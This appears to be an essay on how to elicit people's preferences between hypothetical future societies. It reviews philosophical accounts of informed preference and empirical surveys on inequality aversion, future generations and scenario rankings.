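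Rosati (1995) made a related objection to what she called "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains it by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice between liquorice and peach ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change the eater's tastes, but a life of sympathetic attention to others requires different sensibilities from a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Perhaps she could live one life, forget it, live the other, and then recover both sets of memories, but it is unclear which sensibilities she would use to weigh them.

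Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser with enough empathy to feel her friends' discomfort might want to stop pointing out their faults, but the actual person may lack that empathy and see no reason to listen. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate but whose imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to order a chocolate pie.

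Norlin replies that both arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. He also thinks she has shown that the adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. His weaker standard is more useful for elicitation, since no respondent can exceed it.

Choosing a society makes the problem of many viewpoints worse in one respect, because a complete forecast of a world would include what it is like to be each of its residents. But people often have reasons for choosing a world that don't depend on how any particular life feels. The man who gave up some income growth to halve deaths from air pollution did not need to imagine what each resident's life was like. Sobel's and Rosati's objection therefore matters most when two worlds differ in their whole way of life, as a devout society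 differs from a secular one, and least when they offer similar lives but differ in how many people get to live them.

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts tie people too closely to their present motives and leave no room for wanting to become a different kind of person. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals can count among their motives. This reply fits choices between worlds well, because a man who never visits his elderly neighbours may sincerely want a society in which people like him do.

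### Experiences that no description can convey

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, by the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), begins with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room and sees it. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it. It is personally transformative if it also changes the person deeply, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. She thinks having a first child is usually both.

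She argues that people generally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. To choose rationally on this basis, they need at least an approximate value for each outcome. But they can't know what having a child will be like before they have one, so they can't assign that outcome even an approximate value. She concludes that the choice is not rational, whichever option they take.

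Rules for choosing under ignorance don't solve the problem. The maximin rule, for example, recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but a person still has to know how bad each outcome would be. Paul thinks other parents' descriptions don't solve it either. Somebody who has never tasted Vegemite learns little from hearing that it resembles Marmite, unless they have tasted Marmite.

Critics reply that people need less than this. According to *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), a new experience usually resembles familiar ones, so people often have enough partial knowledge to estimate how much they would like it. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations about the experience are enough for a rational choice.

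How much someone needs to know about an unfamiliar feature of a world depends on how strongly the other features favour one world over another. Suppose a woman compares worlds G and H. In H, most children live in boarding communities from the age of three, which she finds hard to imagine. Everything else about the two worlds is familiar to her and favours G by 4 points on her own scale. If she can be confident that the boarding communities are worth between −3 and +3 points, she should choose G. If she can only narrow their value to between −10 and +10, the description has not given her enough information to rank the two worlds. Paul thinks that nobody can set reasonable limits of this kind on the value of having a child. Her critics think that people often can, and they are probably right about most features of a future society. For example, few people have lived without a car in a city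 designed for it, but many have spent a week somewhere similar.

Paul's argument is also about choices people make by imagining their own experience. She sets aside other reasons for having or not having a child, such as the effect on the environment, but accepts that such reasons could settle a choice if they were weighty enough. They will often be weightier in a choice between societies.

Paul considers whether prospective parents could avoid the problem by ignoring their own feelings and relying on statistics about how parents and childless people fare. Many studies find that parents with children at home are, on average, less satisfied with life. Paul thinks that if a woman has always expected a child to make her happy, it would be bizarre for her to remain childless because of these findings alone. Relying on such evidence is much less bizarre when someone is choosing for other people.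 Someone who wonders whether children would do well in boarding communities should give more weight to evidence about children who grew up in them than to her own feelings about the idea. But no such evidence exists for a society that nobody has tried.

### Wants that adapt to what seems possible

Even people who have lived in a society can give misleading reports of it, because people tend to stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster called these wants adaptive preferences. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. On Elster's account, people don't notice this change in what they want, and it relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to be content with less, and from learning through experience that something is not worth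 having. An adaptive preference tends to change back when the options do, whereas one learned from experience usually lasts.

More information does not necessarily correct an adaptive preference. A woman from a village where girls never went to university may know exactly what a degree involves and leads to, and still not want one, even after Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy. A defender of Brandt could reply that the history of her preference is one of the relevant facts, and that she might start to want a degree once she saw how the preference arose. That may be true of her, but some people will keep a preference after learning where it came from.

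Respondents have adapted to the society they live in now, and this affects how they choose between worlds. A man who has always worked 45 hours a week may call a 24-hour week aimless, partly because he has never thought he could have one. A researcher can ask him to assume that the shorter week is achievable, ask separately how likely he thinks it is, and check whether he tends to rank the worlds he expects more highly. A later section covers the reversal test, which checks for bias towards the status quo.

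The residents of a described world will have adapted to it too, much as patients adapt to a long illness, so a statement that 95% of them are content is weak evidence that the world is good. Elster argued that necessity cannot have shaped what a person wants if she knows she is free to do otherwise. A description should therefore include what else the residents could do, such as move away, change jobs or raise their children differently, because their contentment is stronger evidence if they could leave.

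### Values that later generations may not share

Most of the people who will live in 2090 have not been born, and they may not want what today's respondents want for them. They also cannot vote, so they lack the protection that Christiano thought a vote gives against other people's biases.

Railton's adviser knows more than the person he advises, but people who choose a world for their great-grandchildren know less than the great-grandchildren will about the conditions of that time and what people will care about. If people in 2090 love dense cities, their ancestors' preference for suburbs gives them little reason to be glad to live in suburbs.

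What later people want will depend partly on the world they grow up in, which complicates any attempt to ignore present preferences and predict later ones instead. Suppose world S has compact cities with shared gardens, world T has scattered houses with private gardens, and people in 2090 would score the two worlds as follows.

| | Score for S | Score for T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who grew up in S | 8 | 5 |
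| People who grew up in T | 4 | 7 |

Each group prefers its own world, so a planner who correctly predicted the residents' wishes still wouldn't know which world to build. The planner also can't choose S just because 8 is more than 7, since the two groups' scales are not comparable. People alive today have to decide on other grounds, because only they can do it in time.

Shemmer's condition on advice suggests that a present person's preference about the world of 2090 has a better claim to guide decisions if someone whom the residents of 2090 had good reason to trust could see the justification for it. A preference for clean groundwater easily meets this condition, because people need clean water whatever else they value. A wish that everyone in 2090 should live in a detached house, because detached houses look nicer to people now, probably does not. Present people also have their own claim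 to influence decisions about costs, since they would pay for the railways and flood walls.

Moral convictions are harder to classify. A respondent may want a world without factory farms because she thinks they are cruel. Hearing that people in 2090 will approve of them would not change her mind, just as past approval of slavery does not persuade her that slavery was acceptable. Either she or later generations may be wrong. An interviewer can ask whether she would still choose that world if its residents could not bring factory farms back. If she would, her preference restricts later people more and needs a better justification.

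### Working without full information

Researchers cannot turn a respondent into A+, but they can use parts of these accounts to help the respondent's actual preference meet the tests of comprehension, stability and coverage.

The aim of comprehension is for the respondent to form an accurate impression of the option, in Sobel's sense. Rawls's demand for sympathetic imagination suggests describing an ordinary day in each world from the position of several residents, including some who do badly there. Brandt's demand for vivid and repeated exposure suggests returning to whatever the respondent skimmed. When a feature has no counterpart in her own life, the interviewer can ask what she is comparing it with. If she pictures the boarding communities in world H as the school where she was unhappy, she is judging that school rather than the communities. She also needs to be able to answer "I can't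 tell", because for some features that will be true.

Testing whether a preference is stable requires asking about it more than once, preferably on different days and with the worlds in a different order. This is necessary even when respondents think carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and framing affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If a respondent's answers conflict with each other or with a principle she has stated, the interviewer can point this out and let her decide which to revise.

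Rawls would discard judgements that people make with hesitation. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes people likely to give up a judgement during reflection but is no reason to exclude it from the start. Hesitation is often reasonable when people judge unfamiliar worlds, so it seems better to keep their answers and record how sure they were.

No description of a world can cover every relevant argument, as the ideal of wide reflective equilibrium requires. Rawls settled for comparing his theory with a few familiar rivals. Researchers can similarly limit what a description covers by asking the advocates of each world for the facts most likely to change a respondent's mind, then adding those facts one at a time. Rawls also thought that people should deliberate only as long as the likely improvement is worth the time and effort. An interviewer could stop when several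 important facts in a row have left the ranking unchanged. If the ranking keeps reversing, the researcher should report that the person has no settled preference between the two worlds.

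## Choice experiments between unlabelled societies

The shortest descriptions of possible worlds contain only a few numbers. For more than twenty years, economists and psychologists have asked people to choose between societies that differ in how they distribute income, wealth or health, without naming a country or mentioning a policy. Descriptions this short would fail the coverage test for almost any real decision. But when two societies differ in only one or two respects, the researcher knows what the choice was about and can work out how much of one benefit a person would give up for another.

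### Hiding the respondent's own position

A person earning £90,000 has a reason to prefer a society that treats high earners well. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed a thought experiment to remove such reasons, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their class, sex or ethnicity will be. Macchia and Ariely (2021), in *Eliciting preferences for redistribution across domains*, explain that this is useful in a survey because respondents might otherwise give more to their own income group.

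Survey respondents can't forget who they are, so researchers can only ask them to imagine that chance will assign them a place in society, or to choose for someone whose place nobody knows yet, such as a grandchild. Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance should not assume an equal chance of every position, but surveys often tell respondents to assume equal chances because known odds make the answers easier to quantify.

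This turns the choice into a gamble. A respondent who picks the more equal society may think it is fairer, or may just want to avoid the risk of being poor in the other one.

### Three pie charts

The psychologists Michael Norton and Dan Ariely report the best-known experiment of this kind in *Building a Better America*. In December 2005, they surveyed a nationally representative online sample of 5,522 Americans. Respondents first read that wealth means everything a person owns minus everything they owe. They then saw unlabelled pie charts of nations' wealth, two at a time, and said which nation they would rather join if they were to be "randomly assigned to a place in the distribution".

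One of the three charts showed every fifth of the population owning the same share of wealth. Another showed the actual distribution in the United States, where the richest fifth owned 84%, the next fifth 11% and the poorest two-fifths together about 0.3%. The third, which Norton and Ariely called Sweden, showed a distribution between these two.

About 92% of respondents preferred the "Sweden" chart to the American one. The figure was 90.2% among people who had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, 93.5% among John Kerry's voters and 89.1% among people with incomes above $100,000. Respondents also slightly preferred "Sweden" to perfect equality.

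The "Sweden" chart showed the country's distribution of income, not wealth. Norton and Ariely explain in a footnote that Swedish wealth is "extremely top heavy" and would have contrasted less clearly with the American chart. The result therefore shows that respondents preferred a moderately unequal distribution to a very unequal one, but not that they would want to copy Sweden's distribution of wealth, which they never saw.

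Respondents also gave up little by choosing the more equal nation, since nothing in the charts suggested that it was poorer overall. A cautious person with no opinion about fairness would probably have chosen "Sweden" too, because someone placed at random in the American chart has an 80% chance of landing in a group that owns well below an equal share, and a 40% chance of owning almost nothing.

For the second task, Norton and Ariely removed the veil of ignorance and asked what share of American wealth each fifth of the population owned and what share it should own. On average, respondents thought the richest fifth owned 59% and should own 32%. Women, Kerry voters and poorer people wanted somewhat more equality than men, Bush voters and richer people did, but every group wanted some inequality, though less than it thought existed.

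Macchia and Ariely ran similar surveys of more than 5,000 Americans in March 2015, this time keeping the veil for the ideal distribution. Respondents gave the richest fifth 38% of the wealth, but only 22.6% of good educational resources and 21.6% of the people in good health. Perhaps people care more about equality in schooling and health than in wealth. But the instructions may explain part of the difference, because they barred respondents from giving a poorer group more wealth than a richer one and set no such limit for education or health.

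### Percentages and averages

Few people think about wealth as the percentage that each fifth of the population owns. Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that this explained the surprisingly egalitarian answers to Norton and Ariely's questions. They asked some questions in the same form and others about the average household wealth in each fifth, in dollars.

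The two forms are logically equivalent. Every fifth contains the same number of households, so if the richest fifth owns four times as much as the poorest, its average household must also own four times as much. But respondents gave the richest fifth four times as much as the poorest when they stated ideal percentages, and 50 times as much when they stated ideal averages.

Eriksson and Simpson's explanation is anchoring. People who don't know how to work out a percentage start from an equal 20% for each fifth and adjust it too little. To test this, they also asked about visits to web pages and teachers' salaries. The most popular web pages get vastly more visits than the least popular, while the best-paid teachers earn only a few times what the worst-paid do. People estimated low inequality in both cases when asked for percentages, but when asked for averages they gave much more realistic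 ratios of about 1,000 to 1 for web pages and 2.4 to 1 for teachers' pay.

In a further study, Eriksson and Simpson explained the contradiction to 300 people and asked which ratio better reflected what they wanted. About 57% chose 50 to 1 and the rest chose 4 to 1. This counts against the percentage question, but it hardly shows that 50 to 1 is the public's ideal, since a large minority rejected it. The respondents also weren't a representative sample, since they came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

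Norton and Ariely (2013), in *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, conceded that questions about averages give more accurate estimates of current inequality, but replied that people want far more equality on either measure. With percentages, respondents believed the ratio was about 20 to 1 and wanted 4 to 1. With averages, they believed it was 1,500 to 1 and wanted 50 to 1.

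Their critics accepted this but disputed how much Americans agree with each other. In *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used to study inequality* (2013), Eriksson and Simpson split the answers they had collected earlier by politics. When the question used percentages, liberals' median ideal was 3 to 1 and conservatives' was 5 to 1, which looks like consensus. When it used averages, liberals wanted 50 to 1 and conservatives 200 to 1. They also gave 100 people the average wealth of each fifth in an invented country and asked whether the percentages could be worked out. Only nine people got them right. The richest fifth owned about 79% of the wealth, but those who got it wrong typically answered 20%.

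Changing the wording therefore alters the amount but not the direction of the preference. The 32% figure fails the stability test, and it also fails the comprehension test because most people could not say what it would mean for a household. This criticism applies less to the first task, since choosing between two pictures requires no arithmetic.

### Choosing a society for a grandchild

To measure how much people value equality, a researcher has to see what they would give up for it. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2001), in *Measuring Hypothetical Grandparents Preferences for Equality and Relative Standings*, had people choose between hypothetical societies for an imaginary grandchild to live in. They used a grandchild because most people would care how the child fares but can't know how rich he or she will be. The researchers found that people were fairly averse to inequality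 on average, and also cared a lot about how an income compares with other people's.

Suppose half the people in society A earn £20,000 a year and half earn £60,000, and the grandchild is equally likely to be in either half. In society B, everyone earns the same amount. If the grandparent thinks A and B are equally good, economists call that amount the certainty equivalent of A. It is £40,000 for a grandparent who cares only about the average income, and lower for one who dislikes the spread of incomes in A.

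The usual formula for the value of an income c is:

u(c) = c^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or ln c when r = 1

The parameter r, the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion, determines how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The grandparent values A at the average of u(20,000) and u(60,000), and the certainty equivalent is the single income with the same value. When r is 1, the certainty equivalent is the square root of 20,000 × 60,000, or about £34,600. When r is 2, it is 2 ÷ (1/20,000 + 1/60,000), which is £30,000.

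| r | Value of an extra £1 at £20,000 compared with £60,000 | Certainty equivalent | Average income given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | the same | £40,000 | £0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | £37,300 | £2,700 |
| 1 | 3 times | £34,600 | £5,400 |
| 2 | 9 times | £30,000 | £10,000 |
| 3 | 27 times | £26,800 | £13,200 |

The interviewer can infer the grandparent's r from her choices, without asking her for it. The interviewer first offers a version of B in which everyone earns £34,600. If the grandparent prefers B, her r is above 1. The interviewer then lowers the income in B to £30,000. If the grandparent now prefers A, her r is below 2. A third question, with the income in B set at £32,000, would show whether her r is above or below about 1.5.

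In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (2005), Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman estimated the median r at between 2 and 3. In the example, someone with an r in that range would give up a quarter to a third of average income to remove the gap between the two halves of society.

Their title raises a problem with the veil, which is that a grandparent may choose B only to protect the grandchild from a low income. To separate this motive from a preference for equality, researchers can tell her exactly what the grandchild will earn in each society and vary only how unequal everyone else is. The grandchild then faces no risk, so any of the grandchild's income she gives up shows how much she values equality itself. Carlsson and colleagues measured aversion to risk and aversion to inequality separately and found that most people would pay something to live in a more equal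 society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both.

### Grandchildren in England

Many of these early studies used small groups, often students. *Specific Egalitarianism?* (Costa-Font and Cowell, 2024) applied the method to representative samples of about 2,000 people in England in 2016 and again in 2017. Respondents compared society A, where incomes ranged from £20,000 to £100,000 and averaged £60,000, with one of four versions of society B. In one version, incomes ranged from £30,000 to £70,000 and averaged £50,000. A parallel set of questions replaced income with life expectancy.

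Costa-Font and Cowell used a different measure of inequality aversion, γ (gamma). It is roughly the percentage of income a person would give up to reduce inequality by 1%. They measured inequality by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If incomes are evenly spread across each range, the coefficient is 0.385 in A and 0.231 in B. For someone who finds the two societies equally good:

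γ = ln(60,000 / 50,000) ÷ ln(0.385 / 0.231) = 0.36

A respondent who prefers B has a γ above 0.36, and one who prefers A has a γ below it. Values of γ are not comparable with values of r. Under the formula in the previous example, the same person would have an r of about 2.7.

The survey also measured attitudes directly in 2016 by asking people how far they agreed that reducing inequality is more important than improving the total. Costa-Font and Cowell converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

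| | Grandchild, 2016 | Grandchild with follow-up question, 2017 | Direct question, 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Health | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The estimates are therefore about 0.8 to 0.9 for health and 0.8 to 1.5 for income. The abstract of the 2024 paper mistakenly gives the wider range for health, and the abstract of the published version, Costa-Font and Cowell (2025), *Specific egalitarianism?*, corrects this. A γ of 0.8 means a person would accept an 8% lower income in return for 10% less inequality.

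The two methods gave different values, but the direct question could never have produced a number above 1. The difference in how answers were spread is more informative. Answers to the direct question clustered around the middle of the scale, whereas the grandchild questions split people into one group that seemed strongly averse to inequality and another that seemed to like it. The direct question is also weak in the way all abstract goals are, because it doesn't specify how much of the total anyone would lose.

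The averages from the grandchild method should also be treated with caution. A respondent who chose B in the example showed only that her γ was above 0.36. Costa-Font and Cowell let γ run from −10 to 10 and took the midpoint of the range consistent with each answer, so they assigned her a γ of 5.18. With an upper limit of 5, they would have assigned her 2.68. When they replaced the raw values with predictions from a statistical model, the averages for income fell to 0.55 and 0.33, and those for health fell slightly below zero. Income inequality still bothered people more than health inequality, although the gap in the raw 2017 figures was not statistically significant.

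Some respondents may have misread the questions. In one version of B, incomes ranged from £30,000 to £100,000 and averaged £65,000, so B was both richer and more equal than A. Anyone who chose A either liked inequality for its own sake or had misunderstood the question. About 10% of respondents in 2017 gave a second answer that contradicted their first. A later section covers the e-learning lessons that health economists have tried before similar questions.

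People may also disagree with economists about what counts as more equal. The coefficient of variation always falls when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their order. But *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) reviews experiments in which students compared distributions before and after such a transfer, and generally little more than half agreed that it had reduced inequality. A researcher who calculates γ from a formula may therefore attribute to respondents a choice they didn't think they were making.

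### Why the estimates differ so much

Other ways of asking about inequality produce much lower figures. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) compares earlier studies of income. When respondents choose between whole societies, r is usually between 1 and a little over 3. When they say whether they approve of taking money from a richer person and giving some of it to a poorer one, r is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. In the grandparent's example, the first range means giving up at least £5,400 of average income for complete equality, and the second means between about £500 and £2,700.

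One possible reason is that the second kind of question describes taking money from people who already have it, and respondents may object to that even if they would like the result. Another is that choices behind a veil include people's fear of being poor themselves, which would inflate the first set of figures. Both could be true, but they have different consequences for a government, which could reasonably ignore an objection to taking money if it were only describing goals, but not if it were setting taxes.

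The same gap appears for life satisfaction, which British surveys measure on a scale from 0 to 10. In August 2025, Layard and Oparina told 2,068 UK adults to count helping someone move from 2 to 3 as worth 100, and asked what helping people higher up the scale was worth. The median answer for a move from 9 to 10 was 49, and the answers as a whole implied an aversion of 0.48.

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) used gambles instead, with 300 UK adults. They first described the job, relationships and fitness of five imaginary people, from someone who loves all three to someone too ill to work or visit friends. Respondents rated how satisfied each person would be and chose between certain and uncertain outcomes. Layard and Oparina compared the two sets of results on a common scale,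 where raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100. Raising it from 8 to 10 was worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the gambles.

Poor comprehension explains some of the low figure. In Layard and Oparina's survey, 21% said the questions made no sense at all, and this group's answers implied an aversion of −0.10, or practically no concern for inequality. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, the implied aversion was 0.61. People who don't understand a slider may leave every answer at about the same level, which looks like indifference to inequality. But 0.61 is still far below the aversion implied by the gambles, so the form of the question must matter as well.

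### Agreement between parties, and its limits

The most useful evidence on political agreement comes from a study that varied several features of a society at once. In *Measuring Preferences for Income Equality and Income Mobility*, Lara and Shores surveyed Americans between May and July 2021, asking them to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical future societies. For each society, respondents saw the average incomes of the bottom 20%, the middle 60% and the top 20%, the overall average, the ratio between high and low incomes, and the share of children born into the bottom fifth who would leave it as adults.

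In Lara and Shores's experiment, the computer drew the incomes and the rate of mobility at random, so a more equal society was sometimes rich and sometimes poor, and respondents could see which. In an ordinary poll, somebody who likes equality might oppose it because she thinks equal societies are poor. From thousands of choices between these societies, Lara and Shores calculated how much average income people would trade for each of the other features. The average respondent would give up $2,744 to lower the ratio of high to low incomes by one, for example from 10 to 9.

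Republicans would give up $2,029 and Democrats $3,249, so both parties were willing to pay for more equality. This is better evidence of agreement than the pie charts, because people had to give up money to get equality. The gap between the parties also fits Eriksson and Simpson's finding that liberals and conservatives want different amounts of equality. Cooper and colleagues found no relation between politics and inequality aversion, but their sample had only 54 Conservative and 37 Reform UK supporters, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

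Whether respondents would live in the society themselves seemed to matter little. Lara and Shores asked some people about a society they would live in and others about one they would never live in, and the two groups had the same preferences. This suggests that fear of being poor is not the main reason Americans choose equal societies.

Their figures imply that people would, on average, accept a loss of $4,414 in middle incomes to raise bottom incomes by $1,000. The middle group is three times as large as the bottom one, so for each poor household that gains $1,000, three middle-income households lose $4,414 each, or $13,242 in total. Many respondents might reject that trade, but they saw only average incomes and may not have noticed they were making it.

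Even if people would knowingly accept that loss, the society they chose might be impossible to bring about. Lara and Shores based their figures on real American cities and regions, but they drew some of the figures separately, and nobody knows whether every combination is possible. Norton and Ariely also warn that the distribution their respondents called ideal may not be best for the economy.

People who want the same distribution can also disagree about how to reach it. Most of the liberals and moderates in Eriksson and Simpson's study wanted policymakers to make wealth more equal, while conservatives tended to think the poor should work harder. Lara and Shores point out that some people may want a more equal society but oppose government intervention to create one. This may partly explain why, as Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) note in *What do people value in equality?*, demand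 for redistribution has stagnated, even among the poorest, while inequality has grown.

A respondent who picked the "Sweden" chart was not told what taxes it would require, who would pay them or what would happen to wages while the country changed. To learn whether she would still want that society, a researcher would have to add that information to the description and ask her again.

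## Surveys in which people rank whole futures

Some researchers describe a future society in a page of prose rather than a few numbers. Planners call such a description a scenario, and governments and companies use sets of scenarios to prepare for an uncertain future. Few researchers ask the general public which scenario they want. A page has room for working life, government, housing and wildlife, so it can come closer than a pie chart to passing the coverage test. But two scenarios usually differ in many ways at once, so the researcher can't tell which difference led someone to choose one over the other.

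### Four versions of Australia in 2050

In *A public opinion survey of four future scenarios for Australia in 2050* (2019), Chambers, Costanza and colleagues asked Australians to rank four described worlds. The worlds differed in whether the country would put individuals or the community first, and in whether it would aim mainly for economic growth or for well-being in a broader sense. They named the four combinations Free Enterprise, Strong Individualism, Coordinated Action and Community Well-being.

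Earlier projects had given scenarios names such as "Catastrophe", "Fruits for a Few" and "Lame Duck". These names probably did little harm in small workshops whose members had invented them, but survey respondents would have known from them which scenarios to reject. Chambers and colleagues chose plainer names, described every scenario under the same six headings, and tested the wording on a focus group. They based any mention of damage, such as harm to the Great Barrier Reef, on published research. Respondents could read a one-page description of each scenario and a short invented news report from 2050.

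The main sample consisted of 2,083 adults and was broadly representative of the population.

| | Ranked first | Ranked first or second | Would be satisfied living there | Would be dissatisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community Well-being | 46% | 73% | over 60% | 9% |
| Coordinated Action | 19% | 51% | 50% | 13% |
| Free Enterprise | 21% | 38% | 33% | 30% |
| Strong Individualism | 15% | 40% | 32% | 31% |

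If people had ranked the four scenarios at random, each would have been in the top two half the time, so 73% is a clear preference. The order of the other three depends on whether second choices are counted. Free Enterprise had the second-most first choices but came last when Chambers and colleagues combined first and second choices.

They also surveyed 492 volunteers, who had heard about the project through a press release, a radio interview, one of about 30 organisations or the Australian National University. Of these, 61% ranked Community Well-being first or second. This is lower than in the main sample, probably because many volunteers gave no first choice rather than because support was weaker. The volunteers' published first choices are 47%, 15%, 5% and 5%, which add up to only 72%, so more than a quarter of them seem not to have given one. Among those who did, about 65% chose Community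 Well-being, compared with 46% in the main sample. This is consistent with the volunteers including many more Green Party supporters and people with postgraduate degrees.

Chambers and colleagues thought they had been fairly successful at avoiding bias, partly because every scenario attracted some support. This is weak evidence, because biased wording could have moved a tenth of respondents to the Community Well-being scenario and still left plenty of support for the others, and "well-being" is an attractive word.

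How they bundled the features matters more. They state openly that they worked in a programme of ecological economics, and they decided which economy, which kind of community and which state of the reef belonged together. A respondent who wanted the economy of one scenario and the reef of another could not choose that combination. Someone who believes that economic growth pays for conservation might say that the bundles were wrong. Some respondents complained about how the survey characterised the scenarios, although most of those who commented were comfortable with the descriptions.

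Respondents also said which future they thought Australia was heading toward. In the main sample, 32% expected Free Enterprise, 30% expected Strong Individualism, and the fewest expected Community Well-being. Most people therefore expected a different future from the one they most wanted.

### What people think everyone else wants

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers ran two experiments on what kind of recovery Americans and Britons wanted. In their four scenarios, society either returned to how it was before the pandemic or became fairer and greener, which the researchers called "progressive". Each of these outcomes was paired with power held either by individuals and local groups or by a government that kept its emergency powers.

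In the first experiment, 277 Americans and 300 Britons read all four scenarios in 2020 and rated how much they wanted each to come true. The researchers then identified the scenario each person rated highest.

| | Individuals and communities have power | Government has strong powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to normal | For Freedom: US 14%, UK 16% | Collective Safety: US 7%, UK 10% |
| Progressive | Grassroots Leadership: US 40%, UK 36% | Fairer Future: US 39%, UK 38% |

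To check that people understood the scenarios, the researchers gave 404 other Americans one scenario each. Thirty seconds later, these people placed it on one scale from a return to normal to "building back better", and on another from people power to government power. On average, they placed each of the four scenarios where the researchers intended. This comprehension test is useful, and few such surveys include one, but someone can pass it by grasping only the gist.

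The same 404 people also rated how much they wanted their scenario to come true, on a scale from 1 to 11 with a midpoint of 6. The progressive scenarios averaged 6.5 and the others 4.4, so people were lukewarm about the progressive futures and disliked the others. Judging by the first-choice figures alone, people would seem much more enthusiastic.

The second experiment, in the summer of 2021, had about 800 new participants. Each read only one scenario, and the researchers had rewritten all four to share the same sentence structure. People again preferred the progressive futures on average. The preference was strongest on the left, while people on the centre-right and right mostly had no preference between the two directions. Both samples leaned left, but reweighting the answers to match the politics of each country barely changed the results.

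Preferences about government power were less consistent. In 2020, British respondents wanted a strong government in a progressive future but not after a return to normal. Asking about government power alone would not have revealed this, which is a reason to describe whole worlds. But the pattern did not recur in 2021, when people in both countries preferred less government power in either kind of future.

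Participants in both experiments also estimated how likely each scenario was and how much other people in the country would want it. They thought a return to normal was more likely than the progressive future, and they overestimated how much others wanted a return to normal. In 2021 they believed that others would prefer a return to normal, but the average participant preferred the progressive scenarios. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view and wrongly think that most others don't.

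Some of this gap may arise because people exaggerate their own wish for a fairer and greener world, which sounds admirable, but have no such reason to exaggerate when they guess what their neighbours want. If people really do misjudge what others want, the error could change their own preferences, because people tend to move towards what they believe the majority thinks. Interviewers who want to know what the respondent wants should therefore avoid asking what "society" wants.

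The Australians in Chambers and colleagues' main sample did not make this mistake. When asked which scenario other Australians would prefer, 52% chose Community Well-being, which was the most popular. The Australians only had to pick the winner, while the Americans and Britons had to judge how much others wanted a particular scenario. Even so, the Australian result suggests that people do not always underestimate support for the future they want.

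### Wanting the result but doubting the policy

People may expect a future they don't want because they doubt that their government can deliver a better one. If so, they may also oppose policies meant to bring about the future they do want. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Governing for Future Generations* by surveying about 4,700 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China.

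Most respondents said they cared about people not yet born. On a scale from 0 to 10, the share who answered 5 or higher ranged from 54% in South Korea to 95% in China. A majority in every country also answered 5 or higher when asked whether they would accept a lower standard of living so that future people could lead better lives. Each respondent then considered one policy to reduce either global warming or the national debt. Respondents were told that the policy would help future people but have costs for people alive today. Support was moderate, and lower when the policy involved higher taxes.

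People who trusted their parliament were more likely to support these policies, and trust predicted support more strongly than concern for future generations did. The size of this difference depends on how concern is measured. The team's earlier paper on the same surveys, *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (2020), included willingness to sacrifice in its measure of concern and found that concern and trust predicted support about equally.

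These are correlations, but the surveys also included an experiment. Some respondents rated how confident they were that future people would be better off if the government succeeded in reducing warming or debt. Others rated their confidence if the government only said it was introducing policies to do so. In Sweden, Spain and South Korea, people were less confident in the second case. Both versions had the same goal, so the difference must come from doubts that the government would achieve it. In China the wording made no difference, perhaps because trust in government is high there or because people are reluctant to criticise it in a survey.

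But some people probably doubt that a policy will work because they already dislike it. People who had just answered a question about a tax were less confident in government policies generally, including ones unrelated to tax. Opponents who are asked for their reasons could therefore say that a policy won't work when their real objection is about values.

Telling respondents what each option will achieve is safer. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?*, asked British adults to choose between policies that would save lives or prevent floods in different generations. Most chose policies that would help future generations at least as much as their own. They did not have to give anything up, so their answers may overstate how much they would sacrifice. But the answers are evidence against the idea that people who oppose long-term policies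 are indifferent to those the policies would help.

### Why descriptions of utopia score badly

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopias from existing writings, added some of his own and had several hundred people rate them online. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4 out of 5, even though a utopia's author can leave out every problem.

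In the highest-scoring description, people are free to do anything that doesn't interfere with someone else's life, and technology has made everyone rich enough to afford what they want. This result surprised Karnofsky because his respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing. A utopia he had written around government scored very badly. But the highest-scoring description also states that everyone is happy, fulfilled and has strong friendships. Respondents may have liked that promise more than the freedom, and a respondent who doubted that such freedom would make everyone happy couldn't say so in a rating.

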